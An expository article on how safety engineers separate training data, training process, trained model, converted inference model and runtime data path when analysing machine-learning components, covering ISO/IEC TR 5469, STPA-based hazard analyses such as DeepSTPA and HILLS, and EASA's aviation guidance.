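# Separating data, training, trained model and runtime in the safety analysis of machine-learning systems

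## The parts of a learning system and why safety analysis separates them

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program sets a model's numerical parameters from examples, instead of a programmer writing rules. Carmakers, aircraft manufacturers, factories and hospitals use machine-learning components in jobs where a mistake can injure someone. To build such a component, developers collect data, a training program turns the data into parameters, and other software converts the result to run on the product's processor. The component then receives live input, usually with parameters that no longer change. Faults can enter at any of these steps, and a good test result at one step may provide little information about the next. Safety engineers therefore represent the steps separately and look for the faults and evidence specific to each.

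### Hazard, component failure and safety case

Suppose a robot arm stacks boxes in a fenced corner of a factory, and workers bring pallets to it through a gap in the fence. A camera covers the gap. A neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic with a large number of parameters, classifies each camera image as "person" or "no person". When the output is "person", a controller stops the arm.

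The vocabulary for analysing such a machine comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with control systems that must work correctly for equipment to be safe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) applied it to artificial intelligence in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). The report defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. For tracing causes, it is more useful to define a hazard more narrowly, as a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. In the factory, the hazard is that the arm moves while a person is within its reach.

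A component failure is different from a hazard. The network fails when it outputs "no person" for an image with a person in it. If the arm is parked, that failure creates no hazard, and if the network classifies the next image correctly a thirtieth of a second later, the failure probably does not matter either. The hazard can also arise when every component works. The network may detect a worker at once, but the arm may still need a second to stop when the worker can reach it in half a second. Further training would not fix this, because the fault is in the placement of the fence.

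Failures can also be random, as when a relay wears out, or systematic. Under the IEC 61508 definition, which ISO/IEC later adopted, a systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures. If a network misses workers in dark overalls because no training image showed one, the failure is systematic. Adding a second camera with a copy of the network then gives little protection, because the copy is likely to miss the same people.

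A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the arm, the top claim might be that nobody who walks through the gap is harmed. That claim depends on smaller ones: that the camera covers the whole gap, that the network detects people under the lighting and clothing found in the factory, that the controller reacts within a set time, and that the arm stops before reaching the person. Drawings and stopwatch measurements support most of these well enough, but the claim about the network is harder to support.

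The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national adoption of TR 5469, describes a system similar to the arm, a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras feed a neural network that estimates how far away things are. Ordinary software builds a three-dimensional view from the estimates, checks it for a safety violation and stops the motor if it finds one. The analysis treats only the network and its direct output as machine learning. Existing standards cover everything else, so the new and difficult part of the safety argument is limited to that one component.

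### From requirement to code, and from data to parameters

If the factory had used a light beam across the gap, the requirement might read "cut the power when something interrupts the beam for more than ten milliseconds". A programmer writes a condition that does this. A reviewer can point to the line, a tester can write one test for the requirement and another for each branch of the code, and after an accident an investigator can trace the output back to the decision that produced it.

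The neural network's code performs a long series of multiplications and additions, and it would perform the same series if the network recognised pallets. No line of the code corresponds to "detect any person in the gap". The network detects people because of its parameters, which come from data. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a model without its parameters plays much the same role as a compiler or a software library, because it contains little about the application's purpose. Engineers can often check the model without its parameters by the established methods of IEC 61508, but the parameters need other evidence.

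The choice of training data takes the place of a specification, together with the loss function, which is the formula the training program uses to score the model's mistakes. The requirement is spread across thousands of images, so nobody can trace one piece of behaviour to one statement. Writing a conventional requirement instead is also hard. TR 5469 gives the example of pedestrians, who include people in wheelchairs. Whoever writes the requirement has to think of that case and every similar one.

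Safety measures in a learning system also cannot be separated from one another. In conventional software, an engineer can add a check for one risk and verify it on its own. But if developers add five hundred images of crouching workers to the training data, the retrained model may detect crouching workers better and standing workers worse. Testing is also less effective, because established techniques rely on some correspondence between the structure of the problem and the structure of the code, and a neural network has hardly any such correspondence.

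Some learned models are simple enough to check directly. If a training program produces a rule with four parameters, an engineer can read it, compare it with what physics predicts and approve it like any other formula. TR 5469 reserves its special treatment for models too complex to understand and verify after training, especially neural networks.

### The stages and their notation

The training data, D, are the images of the gap together with their labels, the "person" or "no person" that a human annotator attached to each. The pipeline that produces D consists of collection, selection, labelling and preparation, and every step can go wrong. For example, the photographers may have taken no pictures at night, an annotator may have overlooked a worker behind a pallet, or an attacker may have inserted doctored images. Developers keep some labelled images out of training and use them as a test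 set, which is useful only while it stays independent of D.

The training procedure, A, comprises the training software, its settings, the loss function and the random choices made during training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Two runs on the same data with different random choices usually give two different networks, so a developer who wants to reproduce a model has to record those choices. Errors can arise in training even when the data are good. One remedy in TR 5469 is to treat the training process like a production line and apply failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method of listing how each item can fail and what would result. Some analysts also include the training process in the control diagrams from which they derive hazards.

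The trained model, f = A(D), is the model at the end of training, still inside the training software. Developers do most of their testing at this stage because the tools are readily available.

The product usually runs an inference model, g, which conversion software makes from f, rather than f itself. Conversion may store each parameter with fewer bits (quantisation), delete parameters that seem to contribute little (pruning) and compile the model for a particular chip. Each of these steps can change some answers, so g is strictly a different program from f and needs its own tests. Training and conversion also use different tools. In TR 5469's example, developers train with TensorFlow, a general-purpose package that is difficult to certify, and then convert the model with TensorRT, which is certified. A sound conversion tool is good evidence about the step from f to g, but it provides no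 evidence about whether D contained any night-time images.

The last part is the runtime data path, the chain of sensors, records and transformations that delivers an input x to the inference model, which then computes g(x). In the factory, this path runs from the lens through the image sensor to the software that crops and scales the picture. If a technician replaces the sensor with a newer type whose images are slightly darker, the model may begin to miss people even though g is unchanged. For that reason, aviation guidance treats the model and the data processing it needs as one unit for assurance, called the ML constituent.

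### Frozen models, retraining and online learning

A frozen model's parameters do not change while it operates. Unless the hardware fails, it gives the same output for the same image three years after installation as it did on the first day. This helps a safety case considerably, because test results for g continue to apply to the model running in the factory.

Freezing the model does not stop the factory from changing. New lighting or new uniforms alter the images that reach the model, which specialists call data drift. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given image. TR 5469 gives an example that fits the robot arm well. A model judges how close an operator may safely come to a machine, and then someone raises the machine's speed. The sensors deliver the same measurements as before and the model gives the same answers, but those answers are now wrong.

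Developers usually respond to drift by retraining the model away from operation. They extend D, run A again to produce new parameters, convert the result into a new g and release it as a new version. Because the parts of a neural network are not neatly separable, the evidence for the old version does not automatically carry over, and developers have to repeat tests that the old version passed. Installing the update is also a safety matter, since someone must decide when it is safe to do so and must notice if the installation fails. TR 5469 advises planning for updates from the earliest stage of design, for instance with a protocol for model changes. Even if the arm stores images during operation and the manufacturer trains a new version from them the next month, the model in the factory stays frozen until that version is installed.

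Online learning changes a model's parameters while it operates. The training procedure A runs inside the product on whatever data it encounters, with no labelling team to prepare the data and no test engineer to check the new parameters before they control the arm. The model tested before installation may no longer be the one in use a few hours later. ISO/IEC object more generally that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the behaviour moves progressively away from what the engineers tested. The example classification in TR 5469 therefore admits only offline learning wherever the AI technology performs a safety function, helps to develop one or can affect one indirectly. It allows online learning only at Usage Level D, where segregation from the rest of the system keeps the AI technology from affecting safety functions.

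### An identity for the error rate

Developers usually measure the error rate of f on a test set, but the safety of the people near the arm depends on the error rate of g in the factory. A short calculation relates the two using three kinds of error rate. In each, an answer counts as wrong when it differs from the label, which is the answer that the project's labelling procedure assigns to the image.

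- R_test(f) is the measured rate, the number of test images that f gets wrong divided by the number of test images.
- R_design is the true rate over the intended conditions, meaning the probability of a wrong answer for an image drawn at random from the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component is designed to work. Nobody can observe it directly. It exists for f and for g.
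- R_field(g) is the rate in actual use.

The quantity of interest is R_field(g) − R_test(f), the amount by which the test result understates the errors in use. Adding R_design(g) and subtracting it again changes nothing, and the same goes for R_design(f). Grouping the terms in pairs gives

R_field(g) − R_test(f) = [R_field(g) − R_design(g)] + [R_design(g) − R_design(f)] + [R_design(f) − R_test(f)]

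The bracket with R_field is the error due to distribution shift, which compares one model under two sets of conditions. The middle bracket is the conversion error, which compares two models under the same conditions. The bracket with R_test is the test-sampling error, which compares the true rate of f with its measured rate. Invented figures for the robot arm show how the three errors add up.

| Rate | Value | What the step adds |
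|---|---|---|
| R_test(f) | 2.0% | starting point, measured on the test set |
| R_design(f) | 2.4% | 0.4 points of test-sampling error |
| R_design(g) | 3.0% | 0.6 points of conversion error |
| R_field(g) | 6.0% | 3.0 points of distribution shift |

The field error rate is three times the measured rate, even though every test of f was conducted honestly. A perfect conversion would lower the field rate only to 5.4% if nothing else changed. A larger test set would not lower it, but would tend to move the measured rate from 2.0% towards 2.4%. The remaining 2.0% is the part of the error that testing found, and its causes lie in D and A.

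Each bracket also needs its own kind of evidence. The sampling error can be estimated from the standard error of the measured rate, which is the square root of p(1 − p)/n for n independent test images and an error rate p. At 2.0% and 1,000 images this is about 0.44 points, so a gap of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 images it is 0.14 points, and the same gap would suggest another cause. The test images might not represent the intended conditions, for example because they were all taken in summer, in which case more summer images would not help. The developers might also have consulted the test set so often while choosing between models that it was no longer independent.

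Conversion error is the easiest to check, since the developers can run g on the images they already used for f and compare the answers. Shift is the hardest, because it requires images from actual use in the factory, and somebody has to label them. According to TR 5469, statistical testing can give a confidence interval for the error rate but no hard upper bound, and the interval holds only if the test data are sufficiently similar to the production data.

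The identity always holds because its terms cancel, so it proves little by itself. A bracket can be negative, as when the factory is better lit than the design assumed. The split between conversion and shift also depends on the order of the terms. If quantisation reduces accuracy most on dim images, and dim images are common only in the field, that loss is counted in the shift bracket although conversion caused it. The formula also assumes one fixed g. Under online learning, R_field refers to a different model each day, and the sum would need another term for the change since the test.

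### Errors that the identity does not contain

All the rates are calculated as if the labels were correct. Suppose that in 1% of the test images a worker crouches half hidden behind a pallet, that the annotators marked every such image "no person", and that the network, trained on the same annotators' labels, also reports no person. The scoring counts these images as correct, so the measured rate is 2.0% when the network fails on 3.0%. If the same annotators label the images from the factory floor, the field rate is too low as well, and the identity still holds. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, incorrect labels are among the primary causes of errors in learning. Its example of a labelling policy assigns two independent annotators to each image and a third to a random tenth of the images. This catches careless mistakes but not a labelling rule that leaves out half-hidden people,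 because all three annotators would follow it.

An error rate can also be the wrong thing to measure. Two networks could each make 200 errors on 10,000 test images, an error rate of 2.0%. The first network's errors might all be false alarms, which stop the arm for no reason, while the second's are all failures to detect a kneeling person. The safety requirement concerns people whom the system fails to notice for long enough to be hurt. The error rate doesn't distinguish the first network, which meets this requirement, from the second, which violates it whenever someone kneels.

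How the errors are spread over time also matters. If a network misses a person in 6% of the images that show one, and its misses are independent of each other, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.06 to the fifth power, less than one in a million. If the misses instead come from something that persists, such as dark overalls against a dark wall, the chance of five in a row may be close to 6%. TR 5469 warns that metrics can hide safety problems because they reduce information. For its warehouse robot, it lists measures for the pixel, the image, the sequence of images and the whole data set. It also suggests over-representing rare but severe events in the input data, in proportion to their risk. That seems right, though the resulting error rate no longer estimates how often the network errs in ordinary operation.

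### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its planned successor

TR 5469 uses a coarser division than D, A, f, g and the runtime data path, with three stages: data acquisition; knowledge induction from data and human knowledge, which includes training; and processing and generation of outputs, which includes inference. The stages are meant to draw attention to the data as well as the software, and are expressly not a life cycle. For each stage, the engineer names desirable properties, breaks them down into topics, finds methods for each topic, and derives acceptance criteria from the methods. The criteria then become part of an overall argument, for instance an assurance case (the broader term for a safety case), which must also agree with a general rule for tolerable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

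In the warehouse example, the effect of differences between the training and deployment sites belongs to knowledge induction and processing, while robustness belongs to acquisition and processing. The scheme has no separate stage for converting f to g, which is a weakness when looking for quantisation faults.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how fully existing standards cover it. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely under those standards. For Class II, they need additional methods, which they can identify. For Class III, no adequate set of methods was known when the report appeared. The neural networks in the report's car and warehouse examples are both in Class II.

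TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs but does not set requirements. Those are to come in a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples of application. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part assigns the work to a joint group of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence and the IEC subcommittee on functional safety. *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute DIN's entry for the requirements part, describes a document for use with standards such as IEC 61508, so it will not replace them. DIN lists that part as a project, not a published document. The most recent recorded step is the close of comments on a committee draft of the examples part, dated 11 April 2026 in ISO/IEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*. Until the specification appears, the maker of the robot arm can use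 methods from TR 5469 but cannot claim to comply with it.

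## An automatic brake: putting the training process in the hazard analysis

An automatic emergency brake slows a car when a collision is close and the driver has braked too late or not at all. Sensors measure the distance and speed of whatever is ahead, a controller determines whether to brake, and an actuator applies the brakes. A conventional hazard analysis covers how these parts work together in the car. But if the controller is a neural network, a missing brake command may result from a choice a developer made a year earlier, and a diagram of the car does not include that developer. Some safety researchers have therefore added the training process to the diagram.

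### The five steps of STPA

The diagram belongs to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas described in a 2018 handbook. STPA treats safety as a control problem, whereas failure modes and effects analysis starts from a part that fails. STPA therefore also covers accidents in which every part works, as with the robot arm that stops too late.

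Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, divide the method into five steps:

1. Define the accidents and hazards. For the brake, the accidents are injury and damage in a collision, and the main hazard is that the car is closer to an obstacle than the distance it needs to stop.
2. Model the control structure, which is a diagram of who or what controls what.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning commands or missing commands that lead to a hazard in some context.
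4. Identify causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a correct command might have no effect.
5. Derive safety requirements that prevent these scenarios or limit the damage.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) summarises the handbook's definitions for step 2. A controller is an algorithm, person or organisation that makes decisions in order to control something. A control action is a constraint that the controller puts on the process below it, and feedback is what the controller receives back from that process. The controller also has a control algorithm, which is how it decides, and a process model, which is its picture of the situation. If the brake's process model represents a stationary lorry as moving, the brake command comes late even though the control algorithm is sound. Data that pass between two boxes without constraining either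 are inputs and outputs, not control actions.

In step 3 the analyst takes each control action and tries four ways in which it could be unsafe. The examples here are for the brake command:

- The controller does not provide it, although a stationary lorry is within stopping distance.
- The controller provides it and thereby creates the hazard, for instance by braking fully on a clear motorway with another car close behind.
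- The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command lasts too long or stops too soon, so that the brakes release while the car is still rolling towards the lorry.

The procedure is thorough only for the arrows in the diagram. If no arrow runs from a developer to the training software, the analyst doesn't have to consider what happens if the developer makes a mistake when using it.

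### Thirty-one earlier analyses

To find out how often analysts draw such an arrow, Qi and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for STPA, or the accident model behind it, together with machine learning, learning-enabled systems, or robotics and autonomous systems. The search returned 144 papers, of which they kept 31, published from 2015 to 2023. Autonomous vehicles were the most common subject. All 31 papers deal with safety, and some also deal with security, privacy or reliability. Seventeen modify STPA or combine it with another method. The survey's table lists operation as the only process modelled in 29 papers. The other two, from 2018 and 2020, also model development, and both concern the safety and security of autonomous vehicles.

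Two out of 31 probably overstates the neglect. The search included autonomous systems of any kind, and judging by their titles, some of the papers may involve no learned component, and so no training process to leave out. One is about the trolley of an automatic crane, and another is about emergency shutdown when ships transfer liquefied gas. Even so, the general habit of starting the analysis at deployment is clear enough.

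### From the reward function to the brake command

Qi and colleagues call their extension DeepSTPA and demonstrate it on an emergency brake that another group published in 2017. The brake's controller is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries out actions, here in simulated traffic, and receives a numerical reward after each one. The agent uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward after each available action, called the Q-value. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the total reward. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

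DeepSTPA keeps the five steps but extends the diagram in step 2 to cover the model's development. First, a developer designs the reward function and the simulated traffic scenarios. (For a network that learns from labelled images, this stage would be data preparation.) Both feed into the training stage, where a developer chooses the network's architecture, the balance between trying new actions and repeating successful ones, and the settings of the replay buffer, a store of past experience that the training software reuses. In the evaluation stage, developers run planned tests on the trained model in simulation or in a real environment. They then install it in the car, where the diagram becomes the conventional loop of sensors, controller and actuator. Further arrows let an analyst trace a fault in the car back to the stage where it began. DeepSTPA also shows the layers of the network as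 separate boxes inside the controller.

In the analysis, unsafe control action 1 (UCA-1) is an incomplete reward function, UCA-2 is a wrong setting of the training software, and UCA-3 is the controller not providing the correct signal to the brake. Of these three, a conventional analysis finds only UCA-3. Qi and colleagues explain in words how an incomplete reward function leads to a wrong signal and then to a collision. Some invented figures make it easier to see how both this error and a wrong setting take effect.

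Suppose the agent makes ten decisions a second, and loses 5 points for braking and 100 points for hitting another vehicle. Suppose also that its last chance to prevent a collision by braking comes three seconds, or 30 decisions, before impact. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward n decisions ahead by γ^n. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that a developer sets. At γ = 0.99, the collision counts at that point as a loss of 100 × 0.99^30, or about 74 points. Braking loses only 5 points, so the agent brakes.

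Suppose the designer forgot to include a penalty for hitting pedestrians in the reward function (UCA-1). With a pedestrian ahead, braking still loses the agent 5 points and driving on loses it none, so it drives on without issuing a brake command (UCA-3). Training has worked as intended, because the agent collects the highest reward available. A test that scores the agent with the same reward function will not reveal the fault either, much as a test set with wrong labels hides a classifier's errors.

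For the wrong setting (UCA-2), suppose a vehicle blocks the road ahead. The reward function covers vehicles, but a developer has set γ to 0.9. The collision then counts as 100 × 0.9^30, or about 4 points, which is less than the 5 points for braking, so the agent again does not brake. An ordinary simulator test would probably catch this fault, because the collisions would show up as large losses in the undiscounted score. Both mistakes produce the same missing command in the car, but to find the missing pedestrian, someone has to compare the reward function with the list of road users in the operational design domain.

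This is an advantage of including the developer in the diagram, though the published entries do not make full use of it. A UCA should include the context in which the action is unsafe, but "incomplete reward function design" omits it. A fuller version might be that the developer provides a reward function with no penalty for hitting pedestrians when the brake will operate on city streets. An analyst can derive a requirement from that version that a reviewer can check.

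### Is a kernel size a control action?

The other two entries concern the inside of the network. UCA-4 is a kernel size or stride that is too large in a convolutional layer. Such a layer moves a small window, the kernel, across the image and computes one set of numbers at each position. The stride is the number of pixels the window moves each time. Without padding at the edges, a kernel of width K and a stride of S give (W − K)/S + 1 positions, rounded down, across an image W pixels wide.

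A large stride can lose information. A kernel 8 pixels wide with a stride of 4 takes 23 overlapping positions across an image 96 pixels wide. With a stride of 16, it takes six and skips eight columns of pixels after each one. If a distant pedestrian is six pixels wide and falls within one of these gaps, the layer's output contains no information about them. Qi and colleagues' claim that a larger kernel extracts less information is weaker. Enlarging the kernel from 8 to 16 pixels at a stride of 4 only reduces the positions from 23 to 21, and each position then covers more of the image. A larger kernel may help or harm, depending on the task.

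Even when the stride is badly wrong, it seems a mistake to call it a control action. A stride is a fixed number and does not constrain a process below it in the handbook's sense. The four types of unsafe control action fit it poorly, since a stride cannot come too late or stop too soon. The developer's decision to set the stride at 16 is a control action, and it belongs in the training stage with the other settings. The stride itself is a design property that helps to explain why the controller gives no brake command, so it belongs among the causal scenarios in step 4. A year before DeepSTPA, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) listed an unsuitable kernel size as a cause, which fits better.

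UCA-5 has the same difficulty. It is a gap between the Q-value the network estimates for its chosen action and the actual maximum. In the invented example, the true values are −5 for braking and −74 for driving on. If the network estimates −10 and −90, both estimates are wrong, but it still brakes. If it estimates −5 and −3, it drives on. An estimation error can therefore cause the missing command, but only when it changes how the actions rank.

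The distinction also affects the requirements. Qi and colleagues give four example causes for the gap in Q-values, including poor generalisation to new situations and rewards that come too rarely during training. They propose four remedies: more varied training data, a standard method of balancing new and familiar actions, experience replay, and extra rewards along the way. These are sensible practices in reinforcement learning, but none has a threshold to test against. The brake's control structure already includes a replay buffer, so one of the remedies is already in place. Adding extra rewards also changes the reward function, which could introduce a new version of UCA-1.

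### The comparison with ordinary STPA

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA for learning systems. They base this on a comparison with a published STPA of an emergency brake with sensors, a controller and actuators, using six attributes from that earlier study. They rate STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively". STPA covers hardware and software in operation, and DeepSTPA also covers the model and the development phase. However, they rate DeepSTPA "high" on cost and difficulty, and STPA "low".

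Qi and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves, and no independent team applied the two methods to the same brake. The ratings do not show how many hazards each method found, and there is no count of faults that developers corrected or accidents prevented. The result also follows largely from the set-up, because a diagram with more control actions gives more unsafe ones. Qi and colleagues recognise this when they call the result "non-surprising". It remains unclear whether the additional entries are faults that competent engineers would otherwise have missed.

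The claim that ordinary STPA cannot identify an incomplete reward function as an unsafe control action is correct if the diagram shows only the car. But step 4 requires the analyst to explain the missing brake command, and a faulty control algorithm is one of the standard explanations. An analyst who knows reinforcement learning would very likely trace that fault to the reward function. The handbook's definition of a controller also doesn't exclude developers. DeepSTPA adds a requirement to examine development systematically, so the analysis doesn't depend on the analyst thinking of it at the end. That may well be worth the extra work for a brake, but the comparison can't show that it is.

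A better test would plant known faults in the brake's reward function, settings and software, then give two teams the same number of hours to find them, with only one team including development in its diagram. The number of planted faults each team found, and the number of false leads it followed, would be much better evidence than the six ratings.

### Developers as controllers in a hospital project

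Rismani and colleagues model developers as controllers without modelling the network's internals. One of their three cases is a linear regression model from a Dutch hospital that predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature infants. It is meant to warn physicians before they suspect sepsis. At the time of the analysis, the model was running in shadow mode, meaning it made predictions that clinicians did not use. The lead author analysed three parts of the project, each with its own control diagram.

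| Part of the project | Controllers | UCAs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and processing | Data collection team, hospital database manager, data processing team | 9 | Putting an infant's record in the wrong category, sepsis or control |
| Model development and evaluation | Data scientist or development team | 12 | Simulating the model's use under unrealistic assumptions |
| Clinical use | Physician and warning system | 12 | Ordering a blood culture too late |

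One hazard in the data part shows why the separation is useful. The training data may contain features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis, such as traces of a test the physician ordered. A model can score well by learning to recognise that suspicion. On the ward, it would tend to raise the alarm after the physician had become suspicious, when the warning has lost most of its value. An analysis of the ward alone would record only a late alarm. If the diagram includes the data processing team, analysts can trace the late alarm to the selection of variables, and from there to a causal scenario in which the team never asked physicians what the data meant. The remedy then includes a rule about who consults whom as well as a requirement on the data.

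The clinical diagram has two versions. If physicians may ignore the warning system, they are above it and its alarms are feedback. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the system is above them and each alarm is a control action. The model's parameters and accuracy are the same in both versions. A hospital could therefore change the hazard analysis just by changing its policy, and tests of the model would not detect the change.

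The UCA counts are a poor measure of how dangerous each part is. Clinical use has three control relationships: physician to laboratory, physician to patient, and warning system to physician. Four types of unsafe action for each relationship make twelve, which matches the number of entries. A more detailed diagram would have produced more entries.

Rismani and colleagues say they drew their boundaries around processes rather than the model because the people they consulted controlled data, architectures and metrics, but had little insight into or control over what a model learns internally. This counts against putting individual layers in a control diagram. Someone must be able to fulfil each requirement, and a developer can fulfil one about the choice of variables much more easily than one about the content of a layer.

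The hospital case is limited evidence. It rests on a published article, conversations with two experts who built the system, and simulated clinical use. Experts and co-authors checked the results, but nobody applied an alternative method to the same project. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's views affect the outcome and suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists.

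### Guide words instead of control actions

HILLS, a 2022 method by Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, does not require analysts to decide what counts as a control action. It builds on the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which came from the chemical industry. In a HAZOP, a team divides the plant into nodes, such as a pipe, picks attributes of each node, such as flow, and combines each attribute with guide words like "no", "more" and "late". "No flow" is a deviation from what the designers intended, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and possible remedies. Any departure from the intended design can be a deviation, so the team can analyse a kernel size without classing it as a control action.

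HILLS applies this procedure at three levels, using the example of an underwater robot that finds a dock with a camera and an object-detection network. At the system level, one deviation is that no data flow from the camera to the network. The robot may then follow an erratic path, and one remedy is an acoustic guidance system. At the machine-learning life-cycle level, an annotator may mislabel data, which lowers prediction accuracy. Inside the network, feature extraction may go wrong because of an unsuitable kernel or too few layers. The two lower levels add guide words such as "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", and DeepSTPA later adopted these four as subtypes of unsafe action.

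The terms in HILLS are also more precise. A wrong label is a latent hazard, because it cannot injure anyone until it has affected the robot's behaviour. DeepSTPA has no such category and puts an incomplete reward function and a missing brake command in the same list. To save effort, a team using HILLS may leave out the inside of the network if it has already found and mitigated all the hazards at the other levels.

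The HAZOP's weak point is the connection between levels. Qi and colleagues suggest that deviations with the same guide word may be related, so that "no localisation" at the life-cycle level would prompt the team to look at "no action" at the system level. But the choice of guide words is partly a matter of taste, and they concede that the approach works only in the ideal case where the experts have used identical words. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that assigns probabilities to causes and effects, but its probabilities are illustrative. In STPA, the arrows of the control structure already provide a path from the developer's decision to the car. This is a strong reason to prefer STPA for tracing a fault through several stages, even if a HAZOP is easier to carry out and explain.

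### What studies from 2025 and 2026 measure

More recent work has moved towards experiments and automation. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) analyse a simulated delivery drone whose controller is trained by reinforcement learning. They find it hard to isolate single control actions in a learned controller. They divide the mission into three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) instead of trying to isolate the actions by layers. The agent learns the whole mission at once, but the engineers test each phase separately under varying conditions, including winds of up to 40 miles per hour, sensor noise and delayed motors. They can then observe unsafe actions, such as passing within 0.25 metres of an obstacle.

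Developers then use the findings to change the training. If landings fail in strong wind, they can include more wind in the simulation or add a penalty for touching down too fast, then repeat the tests. This ties the hazard analysis to the training process more firmly than a list of possible mistakes does, and the tests provide failure rates for the safety case. However, conditions used for retraining no longer provide an independent test. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that the method offers no formal guarantee and that people still have to interpret the results.

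Other researchers use large language models to reduce the labour. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied a modified STPA to an application that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They examined only one control action in detail, a developer's action in which data scientists change the version of the language model or its instructions. One unsafe form is upgrading before anyone has studied the effects on the rest of the application.

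These figures measure the analysis's output, but they do not show how many of the 50 hazards were real or how many real ones the analysis missed. Hong and colleagues present the work as a position paper. They report that the analysis quickly became unmanageable and designed controls for only three of the hazards.

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) measures accuracy for one part of the analysis, extracting a system's components from a document. The researchers compared lists produced by language models with a correct list. Recall, the share of the true components that the models found, settled at around 92%. Precision, the share of the listed components that were correct, fell as the researchers added more extraction queries, though further checking queries could remove some of the false entries. At 92% recall, about one component in twelve is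 missing, along with all of its unsafe actions. The researchers also note that the literature contains no structured dataset of STPA results. Without one, it is hard to measure whether any version of the method finds the right hazards.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that deals with omissions later in the process. Conventional software creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, so no combination can drop out by accident. A language model then fills the slots, and an engineer judges the entries. But the engineer must first describe the system and list its candidate control actions. If the list doesn't include the design of the reward function, the software creates no slot for it.

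## Aviation guidance: approving a model frozen after training

A hazard analysis covers only the development steps that the analyst thinks to include. A regulator can reduce this dependence on the analyst by listing in advance the steps for which it wants evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did so in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person who makes every decision and carries out every action. Level 2 systems can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees and can override them. The paper is not law, but companies can learn from its objectives what EASA is likely to expect when they apply for approval of an aviation product that contains machine learning, such as an aircraft system or an air traffic control tool.

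Existing aviation standards rely on tracing each requirement down to lines of code and on measuring how much of the code the tests execute. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure is of little use for a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100% coverage. EASA therefore adds learning assurance, planned and systematic work to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting system must meet its requirements, perform well on new data and withstand difficult conditions.

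### System, subsystem, constituent and item

Suppose a light aircraft has a landing aid that finds the runway in images from a forward camera and shows the pilot where the aircraft is relative to the correct approach path. EASA has studied a system of this kind with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, but the details and figures here are invented.

In EASA's terms, the whole landing aid is the AI-based system. It contains conventional subsystems, such as the cockpit display, and at least one AI-based subsystem, such as the part that locates the runway. An AI-based subsystem contains at least one ML constituent (EASA writes "AI/ML constituent"), a bounded collection of hardware and software items that together support one function. One item contains the neural network, and the others are conventional, such as a program that crops and scales each picture for the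 network and another that converts the network's output into a position.

Existing standards cover the items that contain no model. EASA introduced the constituent as an extra level between subsystem and item because the network and the programs around it must be assured together. If the scaling program makes the runway look narrower than it is, the network may overestimate the distance, even if it performed well when engineers tested it alone. Testing the whole constituent can reveal this error.

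EASA divides the operating conditions in a similar way. The system has an operational domain, which might state the permitted altitudes and weather. The constituent has a more detailed operational design domain, which can add properties of the camera image such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The constituent's domain may be narrower than the system's. For example, if the network works only in clear air, the rest of the system has to deal with fog. Occasionally a range in the constituent's domain is wider, because training on conditions slightly beyond a limit can improve the model's performance within that limit.

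Each item in an aviation system also has an assurance level. Level A is for items whose failure could be catastrophic, and lower levels are for less severe consequences. EASA initially accepts no ML constituent that contains an item at level A or B. If the model learned from unlabelled data, the highest level EASA accepts is D. EASA also does not allow the assurance level of any item inside an ML constituent to be lowered. Experience with the guidance is still limited, and for some of the hardest objectives EASA has no accepted method of showing compliance at the highest levels.

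### The W-shaped process

Conventional aircraft development follows a V. Engineers refine requirements down the left arm, from the aircraft to the code, then test up the right arm, from the code to the aircraft. EASA and Daedalean extended this to a W in a joint project that ended in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps, which lead from requirements to a verified trained model and from there to a verified inference model.

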